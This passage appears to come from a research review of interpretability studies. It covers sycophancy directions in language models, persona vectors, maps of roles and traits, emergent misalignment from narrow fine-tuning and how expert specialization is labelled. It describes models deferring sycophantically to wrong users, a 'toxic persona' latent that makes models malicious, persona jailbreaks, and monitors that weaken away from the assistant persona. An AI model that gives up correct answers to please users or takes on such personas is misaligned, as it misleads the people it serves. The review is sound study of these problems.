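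The selective steering also follows from this. Adding $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{t}$ pushes the model toward agreement and toward false answers. When the user is wrong, both pushes favor the user's answer, so sycophantic agreement rises. When the user is right, the pushes oppose each other, and genuine agreement hardly changes. Subtracting $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{t}$ reduces genuine agreement but leaves sycophantic agreement unchanged.

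Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Cases where the model disagrees with the user and is wrong would help test this, because the answer is false but the model isn't deferring to anyone. If the same direction separates true from false answers whether the model agrees or disagrees, these results can be explained without a separate representation of sycophancy.

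Other studies disagree about how closely sycophancy and truth are connected. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the same attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, write both a lying direction and a sycophancy direction. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), however, steering Gemma-3 along a truthfulness direction improved its accuracy but did little to keep it from abandoning correct answers when users challenged them. Steering along a sycophancy direction greatly reduced those reversals and hardly affected accuracy. Deferring to a user therefore seems to involve more than a general signal for truth, at least when the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

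The filter for what the model knows also limits what the steering results can show, because it removes the questions that a model gets wrong, where taking the user's word could help. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, included such questions. In each of two open models, they zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users' unsupported claims. Afterward, the models were also less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although their general abilities barely changed.

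About a third of these weights also appeared when the team repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, compared with 70% to 85% when it repeated the original search with new examples. Sycophantic agreement therefore seems to share part of its mechanism with learning from the conversation. Suppressing it could make the model worse at correcting its mistakes, even without harming genuine agreement on questions the model already knows the answer to. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism supports inflated feedback or excessive validation, which is another reason not to treat sycophancy as a single behavior.

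### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, split sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion types. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim and the user objects. In the opinion conversations, the model takes a more neutral position than the user, and the user objects. The model's next reply is sycophantic if it abandons the model's original position.

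The same two categories looked almost like one behavior in Gemma-3-12B but like two in Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Llama, steering with one combined vector reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% at best before too many replies became unclear, while separate vectors reduced it to 7%.

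Factual and opinion sycophancy may look unified in Gemma partly because it uses similar phrasing for both. A classifier that used only the words in Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. In the published examples, Gemma told one user they were right to challenge it and another that they were right to push back. A probe that detects such phrases will transfer well between facts and opinions, regardless of the mechanism that produced them.

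Baez and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy. The probes did so perfectly in both models, even though Gemma's two directions were nearly the same. But probes separated non-sycophantic replies about facts from those about opinions about as well, scoring 0.99 in Gemma and 1.00 in Llama, so they were probably detecting whether the conversation concerned a fact or an opinion. Testing whether a probe or steering vector for one category works on the other is much more informative.

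### Splitting sycophancy by motive

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. They formed three "modes" by combining facets, the narrow traits in HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits.

| Mode | Supposed motive | Stronger facets | Weaker facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive affiliative | Keeping a relationship warm | Gentleness, flexibility, dependence | Prudence |
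| Strategic ingratiation | Gaining approval or status | Flexibility, liveliness | Sincerity |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant | Avoiding backlash | Flexibility, anxiety | Prudence |

For each combination, they wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, describing a person who fit it. A fourth prompt described someone balanced and honest. They then ran Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under all four prompts. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. The model thanked the doctor under all four prompts but raised the doubts only under the balanced, honest one.

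The activations separated perfectly into the four groups. A clustering algorithm recovered the groups without labels, and linear probes were 100% accurate from layer 14, the earliest layer examined. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language-model judge that read only the replies identified the prompt behind them 57.8% of the time. Chance was 20% because the team had added an anti-sycophancy prompt, making five in all. The judge correctly identified 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant replies and usually classified them as affiliative. A second judge scored 57.5% overall.

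Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model despite producing similar behavior. But the comparison favors the activation probes, which learned from about 3,000 labeled examples, while the judges had only instructions. A classifier trained on the replies might have done considerably better than the judges.

The evidence for separate mechanisms is also weak. The modes used largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the affiliative mode than for the others, and none mattered specifically for ingratiation or conflict avoidance. Removing the 32 leading directions for a mode had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the entire layer, after allowing for the effect of removing random directions. Adding a few of these directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the shift for ingratiation, but the results for the other two modes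 varied greatly between situations.

### Three kinds of sycophancy or three kinds of prompt?

The perfect separation may only show that the model had read different instructions. Jain and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For most of their analyses of the geometry, they also subtracted the activation for the same situation under the neutral prompt. This removes most of the situation's effect and leaves the effect of replacing one fixed paragraph with another. Every example of a mode contains the same paragraph, so testing on new situations doesn't rule out this explanation.

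Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 new scenarios without any persona prompt. Twenty were neutral. In the other 60, 20 for each mode, the situation itself supplied the reason to give in: a vulnerable person wanted reassurance, agreeing could bring recognition or promotion, or an angry person threatened retaliation. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. They argue that the model therefore represents the modes themselves and not just the wording of the persona prompts.

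This test replaces one difference between the prompts with another, because distress, promotion and retaliation are different topics. The new probe may have detected only the topic. The test also measured only activations, so it doesn't show whether the model gave in to anyone.

Transfer between the two set-ups is better evidence, because a probe trained on the persona prompts can't succeed on the new scenarios by recognizing those prompts. At first the probe barely transferred, with accuracy of 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22, compared with 33% by chance. The team then standardized the two sets of activations separately to remove the constant shift that a persona prompt causes. Accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, then fell to about 63–65% in later layers.

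Some information about the modes carries over, but shared vocabulary or subject matter could explain this. The ingratiation prompt includes the words "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and its scenarios offer recognition, promotion or belonging. The affiliative prompt describes someone who seeks reassurance, and in its scenarios the other person seeks reassurance. The conflict-avoidant prompt refers to backlash and confrontation, and its scenarios involve retaliation and confrontation.

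The researchers concede that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations instead of motivational states. They call the modes' names convenient labels and don't claim that Gemma feels warmth or fear. But they maintain that the modes are causally distinct, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects of removing the modes' directions. They had not yet tested whether steering could move the model from one mode to another.

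Their conclusion about Gemma's normal behavior may depend on which motives they listed. At layer 18, the neutral prompt's activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of comparisons, and the team infers that the model avoids conflict by default. But one of the three modes had to be closest, and a prompt for someone polite but honest might have been closer still. When the team compared replies instead of activations, the neutral prompt was most often closest to ingratiation.

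### How to test a motive

Outcome-defined categories have an advantage because the model's reply can contradict the researchers' expectations. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 6, the reply doesn't count as sycophantic agreement, even if the researchers hoped to elicit it. In the motive study, the label came from the prompt, so no reply could show that it was wrong.

Claims about a model's motives can still be tested. A model that agrees with users to win their approval should agree less when they won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this in four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, using questions the models could answer correctly. The user endorsed a wrong answer, and the researchers told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The user's claim changed the models' answers by about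 the same amount in both cases.

The source of the claim mattered more. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it was the user's own belief, but they followed users somewhat more than they followed a neutral third party. This suggests that they give a user's belief too much weight as evidence, which they could do without any wish to please.

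The result doesn't rule out approval-seeking. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would affect their scores, which could have removed a reason to please the user even when the user was watching. Training on human approval could also leave a model with a habit of agreeing that continues when nobody is watching.

A similar experiment could test the three proposed modes by keeping the claim and the speaker the same and varying only whether disagreement would hurt someone, lower the model's status or provoke anger. Researchers would use many wordings for each pressure and check whether the model gave in. If the conflict-avoidant direction represents conflict avoidance, removing it should make the model less likely to give in to anger without much changing how it responds to distress or offers of status. If removing any of the three directions had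 the same effect under all three pressures, there would be little reason to think they represent different motives.

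## Persona traits and roles: maps drawn from a list

Anthropic researchers have turned seven character traits, including sycophancy, into "persona vectors", directions they can add to a model's activations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The method needs only the trait's name and a short description. Other teams have applied versions of it to hundreds of traits and roles and then studied how the directions are arranged, in effect mapping the characters a model can play. A trait or role that isn't on a team's list can't appear on its map, and the list also affects which differences between characters look largest.

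### From a trait name to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that takes a trait such as "evil" and its description, and writes prompts that bring out opposite behaviors. The researchers then compute the difference between the model's mean activations during the two sets of replies. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses the same method. It contrasts replies to the prompt "Respond like a strategic planner" with replies to "Do not plan or outline", so the contrast set consists of replies in which the model avoids the trait because it was told to.

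The Anthropic team mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Steering the model with each of the three main vectors produced the trait it was named for. Each vector also became active before the model started a reply that showed its trait, so it can serve as a warning.

The choice of trait names still shapes the results in advance. As with classes of refusal, starting with seven names produces seven vectors, however the model organizes its behavior. Researchers also define each trait through the description they write, and its absence through the prompts they use to discourage it. A vector can also respond to more than its name suggests. The sycophancy vector, for example, responded to some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which few people would list as sycophantic behavior.

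The standard recipe for finding a trait's vector fails more often for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) distinguishes traits that a model shows by default, traits that steering can bring out, and traits for which the recipe yields no vector. The researchers recovered a missing vector by taking it from a related fine-tuned model, so the recipe's failure doesn't show that a model has no representation of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out a similar limit early in training, when models may not yet write well enough to act out a trait.

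Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, measured how often the recipe fails in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 402 scales, each running between two opposite traits, such as cruel and kind. When they told the model only which trait to show, they got enough clear replies for 255 scales. On 54 scales, one end was morally worse than the other, and for 18 of these the model didn't act out the harmful end often enough. Asking it to play a character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", fixed all 18 and raised the total to 385 scales. A map made from trait names alone would have left out those 18 scales, which cover the kind of harmful traits safety researchers most want to study.

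### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped roles instead of traits. They worked with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each role had five system prompts, so the 240 questions produced 1,200 replies per role from each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

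A language-model judge separated replies that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind separately, so one role could produce two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 vectors in total. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance.

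The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default persona, the helpful assistant, lies almost at the consultant end. To compare models, Lu and colleagues correlated the positions of the roles along each component:

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
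| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

The first component is clearly similar across the models, and the later ones may be more similar than they appear in the table. When several components account for similar amounts of variance, small differences can change their order or mix them together. One model's third component could then be a blend of another's second and fourth. Comparing the space spanned by each model's first five or ten components would be a fairer test.

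The agreement on the first component is also less independent than it looks, because all three models received the same roles, prompts and questions. Principal component analysis finds the largest differences among the vectors, and a list that includes both ghosts and consultants already contains a very large one. A list of 275 professions might have produced a different first component. The questions also matter, because Lu and colleagues wanted questions that would make characters sound different.

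In ordinary use, personas account for much less of the variation. Lu and colleagues applied their components to 18,777 replies from a large collection of chats, and these explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. They think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the replies. The components may therefore describe well how characters differ but still miss about two thirds or more of the variation between chats.

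Lu and colleagues suggest that models acquire these dimensions before they learn to be assistants, because the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, gave nearly identical components. But the researchers ran both models on the chat version's replies, and any competent language model would probably represent a ghost's monologue differently from a consultant's advice. Better evidence comes from steering base models toward the assistant end of the map, which made them describe themselves more often as people in supportive jobs, such as therapists, and mention a religious purpose less often.

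### Does the Assistant Axis depend on the list?

Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activation for all fully played roles from the average for the default assistant. They recommend this method over using the first component, because another model's first component might be something else. In the middle layer of each model, the two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.71.

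This means the assistant is compared with whatever roles are on the list, so adding fifty demon roles would move the axis. Steering along the axis does change behavior, though. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to claim that they had lived a human life or had another identity. Qwen, for example, said it was born in São Paulo when playing an economist. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Lu and colleagues also kept activations from falling below a typical assistant level along the axis, which cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

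But distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies across roles, at 0.39 to 0.52. Angels and demons, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model that had been playing a demon gave more harmful replies. A developer who monitored only this axis would get much the same reading for both characters.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with 240 traits in place of roles. Again, relatively few components explained most of the variance. The first had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. So a contrast between assistant-like and other characters can appear even when the list doesn't contain roles.

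The rerun is a weaker test than it appears because the two lists had similar origins and went through the same pipeline, so they could share the same gaps. If a language model trained to be a good assistant helps choose the words, many of them may describe either a good assistant or its opposite. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that they may have missed some dimensions. A more demanding test would use a list from a different source.

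### Trait geometry and human impressions

Geng and colleagues used such a list, with scales from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters. The data contain 77 million ratings from 3.4 million people. Two traits are close in these data if the same characters get high ratings on both. The team also measured how close the trait directions are to each other in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then checked whether traits that were close in the ratings were also close in the model.

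The two tables correlated at 0.765 across 385 scales, and shuffling the scales gave correlations near zero. Near-synonyms could have inflated the result, since a model that has learned only which words have similar meanings will place them together. With near-synonyms removed, the correlation was still 0.708.

Two components accounted for 59% of the variance in the model's trait directions. The first (37%) separated traits such as knowledgeable, diligent and precise from ones such as ignorant, lazy and vague. The second (22%) separated kind and friendly traits from cruel and unfriendly ones. Psychologists have found similar dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of one another since the 1960s, although personality questionnaires usually divide traits into five or six factors.

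The first component also looks a lot like the one Lu and colleagues found with their 240 traits, since both put careful, orderly traits at one end. This is some evidence that the pattern holds for a list with a different origin. But the studies used different models, so the resemblance is based on trait names, not on a comparison of the directions.

The way Geng and colleagues chose characters may have raised the correlation with human impressions. For each end of a scale, they had the model play the five characters people had rated most extreme. Two traits with the same top characters would then share prompts, making their directions more similar even if the model did not otherwise represent the traits as related. When the team used only trait names, the correlation on the 220 scales that worked with every type of prompt fell from 0.775 to 0.635, which is a safer estimate and still high.

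The choice of characters also changed the directions. Two directions for the same trait, built from different pairs of characters, typically had a correlation of about 0.6, compared with almost 0 for unrelated traits. Directions for the same trait are therefore recognizably similar, but they depend a good deal on which characters are used. The method even produced directions for scales such as "Coke–Pepsi" and "Greek–Roman", though these matched human impressions poorly. Geng and colleagues also point out that an arrangement matching human impressions doesn't show that the model uses it when it writes.

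### The same trait in a different persona

Researchers usually compute a trait's direction while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona the model was playing. The changes were consistent across traits and personas, and they correlated with differences in how well probes and steering worked. A monitor built on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when developers most need it, as the model moves away from that persona.

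Some of the change could come from wording. An assertive pirate and an assertive librarian use different words, so an average over their replies would differ even if the model represented assertiveness the same way for both. But worse probes would be a practical problem whatever the cause.

Some internal signals stay the same across personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes probes that predict which of two tasks a model will choose. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, one direction kept tracking the models' choices even as different prompts and situations changed their preferences. A model could have a common signal for "I would choose this" that is attached to different tasks in each persona. Traits like assertiveness may have no such common signal, or the usual method may mix it with the persona's style.

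The comparison personas also matter. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied 14 personas: five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. They gave three models statements that each persona would or wouldn't make. The two kinds of statement separated most clearly in the final third of the layers. Because the models only read statements, this shows where they represent the attitudes in a text, which may not be where they produce their own persona.

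The team searched Llama 3's last layer for the entries that responded most distinctively to each persona, then used them to pick out that persona's statements. The table shows precision, the share of selected statements that belonged to the persona, for two contrast sets.

| Persona | Compared with statements it would reject | Compared with other personas in its group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 0.42 |
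| Openness | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Opposition to LGBTQ rights | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Moral nihilism | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Agreeableness looks perfectly distinct in the first column and barely distinct in the second. One likely reason is that statements about being agreeable, open or conscientious all sound favorable. The entries that separate agreeable from disagreeable statements might mostly reflect that tone, which would not help distinguish agreeableness from openness. Neuroticism, the only unflattering trait of the five, remained easy to identify.

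Cintas and colleagues also counted the entries that all the personas in a group shared. The five ethical theories had 17.6% of the layer's entries in common, the four political positions 9.4% and the five personality traits 7.6%. They conclude that the model represents political views more separately than ethical ones. Even so, the largest overlap among the political personas was between conservative and liberal, which people would call opposites. Both cover politics in general, while the other two personas are each about a single issue.

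### Finding a persona without naming it first

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a persona in GPT-4o without starting from a list of traits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they studied how fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad car advice, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. They compared the model before and after this training.

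They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. First they ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. Then they steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that made it misbehave most without making it too incoherent. They named the latents only after this selection, based on the texts that activated them most.

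The strongest of the ten latents was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to quotes from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and scathing reviews. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire latent could produce factual errors.

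Few people would have put sarcasm on a list of dangerous traits. The Anthropic team fine-tuned models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to math problems, and reported increases in evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the three traits it was mainly studying. The two accounts are compatible, but the team could not have found a sarcastic persona using the vectors for those three traits.

Wang and colleagues still needed a category to decide which latents mattered. They defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and didn't count merely wanting more power. A different definition could have selected ten different latents. The ranking was less sensitive to the choice of data, since the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100 when they used the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

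In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Most of the latents that increased had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the team chose about 30 per model by reading their descriptions. Following earlier work, they prioritized latents related to jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. Sarcasm's reappearance is less surprising because the earlier work had discovered it and this team was already looking for it.

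The hand-picked latents did produce misaligned replies much more often than random ones. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same high-ranking pool, which produced misaligned replies at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. A list with "evil" as its only entry would have grouped together the different kinds of villain that the three strongest latents produced in Gemma 2. One wanted the world to worship it, another prescribed how men and women should behave, and the third tried to rally a movement.

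### Do the two routes meet?

If "evil" and "toxic persona" were two names for one thing, their directions should be nearly parallel. But a low cosine wouldn't show that they are unrelated, because the "evil" vector could combine many latents. Suppose it is the sum of $n$ perpendicular latents of equal length. Its cosine with each of them is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{evil}}, \mathbf{d}_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

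which is 0.41 for six latents and only 0.2 for 25.

The number of latents found depends partly on the size of the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a kind of sparse autoencoder trained jointly on a model before and after fine-tuning, which makes it easier to find what changed. Increasing the dictionary to about 114,000 entries produced around six related latents for different harmful behaviors, up from one or two with a smaller dictionary. So a search without trait names doesn't produce a fixed number of evil personas either. A better comparison than a single cosine would measure how much of the "evil" vector all the misalignment latents can reconstruct together, and test whether ablating them stops the vector from working.

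There is better evidence that the two approaches converge on the assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined latents whose activation fell after training on bad advice. The latent whose activation fell most responds strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Restoring that activation brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Steering toward the latent made answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away from it made them abstract and whimsical.

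This latent is much like the Assistant Axis, which runs from consultants to bards, but OpenAI found it without a list of roles. The training data may have helped OpenAI find it, because a model trained on bad advice is likely to lose whatever it uses to give good advice. But the latent also responds to the start of the assistant's turn, which suggests that it represents more than advice. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so outside researchers can't compare the two directions in that model. In an open model, they could compute the axis from a list of roles and check whether the latents whose activation falls after fine-tuning point in the same direction as the axis.

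## Specialist neurons and experts: how the label list decides who specializes

OpenAI's researchers named the toxic persona latent by reading the texts that activated it most. Interpretability researchers have long used the same method to decide what a single neuron does, and their conclusion can depend on which texts they search.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem with BERT, a language model from 2018. They treated each of the 768 entries in BERT's final activation as a neuron and found the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described someone taking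 out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

A team that searched only Quora could have reported neuron 221 as a neuron for song meanings. Other neurons also showed different patterns in different datasets, with an average of about 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four. When two annotators read the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons, both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for sets of random sentences. Both also saw a pattern for 82% of random directions, so a readable pattern didn't show that a neuron was a natural unit of the model.

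Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbors, so they often share a subject, and those neighbors differ between datasets. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed a common word becoming steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, though that is still far above chance.

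A list of labels can have the same effect as a collection of texts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a vision model that recognizes scenes. They used a method that scores the overlap between the parts of an image that activate a neuron and the parts that people have labeled as a bed, a car and so on. The method names the neuron after the label with the highest score. The researchers named 123 neurons twice, once using the labeled image collection ADE20k and once using Pascal.

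One neuron was named "bathtub" using ADE20k and "cat" using Pascal. Another neuron's name changed from "pool table" to "horse". The number of neurons with very different names is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, about half of the neurons in either case.

Most of these neurons probably don't respond to both things, since only seven of the 69 passed the method's threshold of 0.04 for both names. The names more likely differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The method also returns the best match even when it is poor. The bathtub score was 0.040 and the cat score 0.055, so neither name described the neuron well. By comparison, a neuron that both collections named "car" scored 0.218 and 0.156.

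Directions were no more stable than neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers for the same 32 concepts on each collection. Most classifiers worked well, but the cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept averaged below 0.1. The two directions for "rock", for example, were nearly perpendicular.

### A brain response that nobody had listed

Neuroscientists have had a related problem with brain regions. More than 20 years ago, Nancy Kanwisher discovered regions of the visual cortex that respond selectively to faces, and researchers later found others for places, bodies and words. They found most of these regions by looking for them specifically. "There could be other things that we might not think to look for," Kanwisher told MIT, where she works.

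In 2022, Meenakshi Khosla, Kanwisher and colleagues looked for specialization in the brain without a list of categories. They applied matrix factorization to brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs, breaking the responses into a few components. Each component consists of a response to every image and a weight for every location in the brain. The components included the known categories and an unexpected one. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) reports that this unexpected component correlated strongly with how prominent food was in the image. Other teams also found food responses in the same scans. For example, *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports two food-selective regions across eight people.

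Researchers needed categories to name the result of the search, though not to run it. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, suggest that part of the response concerns objects that people pick up and handle. They compared tools with food that people eat by hand, using animals as the contrast set for both. The areas that responded to food and to tools overlapped by about 43% in a tool-responsive region on the side of the brain, about 36% in a region on the underside, and about 20% in a parietal region.

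The evidence from the side region is the most interesting, because other objects didn't activate it more than animals did. They did activate the underside region more than animals did, so the overlap there may only mean that neither food nor tools are alive. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that some earlier studies used tools as the contrast set for food. Those studies could not have found an area that responds to both, because subtracting the response to tools would have removed it. Their own experiment has a similar limit, since it included only graspable food and didn't test foods such as soup.

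### How enrichment depends on the list

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are much larger than neurons, but researchers still need a list of categories to say what each one does. The model may work best when the data is divided differently from that list. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a small image model on sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. When they assigned one expert to each class, the model's error in redrawing the sketches was 16.6. When the model learned its own routing, the error was lowest with seven experts, at about 15.7.

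Seven experts have more capacity than five, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But adding experts beyond seven made the results worse, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. People draw some cats as a face and others with a whole body, and an expert for each style could be more useful than one for all cats. The learned assignments still had a correlation of 0.80 with the human classes, so the labels weren't arbitrary, even though they weren't the best ones for redrawing sketches.

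In language models, researchers often measure specialization by enrichment, which is a category's share of an expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens:

$$\text{enrichment}(c, e) = \frac{\text{share of expert } e\text{'s tokens in category } c}{\text{share of all tokens in category } c}$$

A value of 1 means the expert gets the category at the normal rate. Suppose code makes up 20% of the corpus and Java makes up 2%. Half of one expert's tokens are Java, and the other half are not code.

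| List used | Expert's share | Corpus share | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: code | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Fine: Java | 50% | 2% | 25 |

Both rows describe the same expert. The coarse list makes it look mildly specialized in code, and the fine list makes it look like a Java specialist.

The coarse value is always an average of the fine values, weighted by how common each subcategory is. Java is a tenth of all code, and this expert handles no other code, so its enrichment for code is

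$$\frac{2}{20}\times 25 + \frac{18}{20}\times 0 = 2.5$$

Averaging can hide a preference completely. If 10% of another expert's tokens are Java and 10% are other code, its enrichment is 5 for Java but 1 for code. A team using only the coarse list would conclude that this expert has no preference for code.

Enrichment also has two upper limits. The first depends on the category's share of the corpus. Even an expert that processes only code can't have an enrichment for code above 5 in this corpus. The second depends on the expert's share of all tokens, because an expert can't process more Java than the corpus contains. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the router sends each token to 4 of 32 experts, so an average expert gets 12.5% of all tokens and can't have an enrichment above 8 for any category. Only an expert that gets at most 4% of the tokens can reach an enrichment of 25. Raw values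 from different models or label lists therefore can't be compared directly.

A high enrichment doesn't mean that an expert processes only one kind of input, either. The invented expert has an enrichment of 25 for Java, but half of what it processes is something else. Much of the disagreement about real experts is over how to describe the rest of what they process.

### Four studies of experts

Four studies from 2026 examine what experts in current models specialize in. Two of them, by Lasy and colleagues and by Herbst and colleagues, reach nearly opposite conclusions. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues) describes experts for narrow subfields, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues) looks at the neurons inside the experts.

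| Study | Models | Categories | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | 16 text sources; about 50 clusters of latent descriptions | Why the router selects an expert |
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE, ERNIE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10 to 5,000 clusters of the model's vocabulary | Which tokens an expert receives and promotes |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Latents of a layer's output | What an expert contributes to the output |
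| Zhou and colleagues | Six, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Five domains, four of them in two task formats | Which neurons contribute most in each domain |

No two of these studies use the same categories, and only some of them measure the same thing.

### Broad sources and unrelated topics

Lasy and colleagues compare the hypothesis that each expert covers a coherent domain, such as medicine, with the hypothesis that each covers a collection of small, unrelated topics, which they call superposed specialization. They give two reasons to expect superposed specialization. Topics that rarely occur together, such as spices and computer code, can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, so if a batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

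Their first test used 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection with sources such as GitHub, arXiv and PubMed. They ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b and computed the enrichment of each expert for each source. Some experts were highly enriched for GitHub or arXiv, but most values were close to 1. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

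This is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b doesn't divide its experts by source, but weak evidence about finer topics, because a GitHub value of 1 could hide a preference for Java, as in the invented example. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant domains could cut across the sources or depend on syntax instead of topic.

Their second test used finer categories. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that did most to make the router select it. They had a language model describe each latent, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by similarity. An expert with one coherent domain should have all 20 latents in one cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Latents scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy

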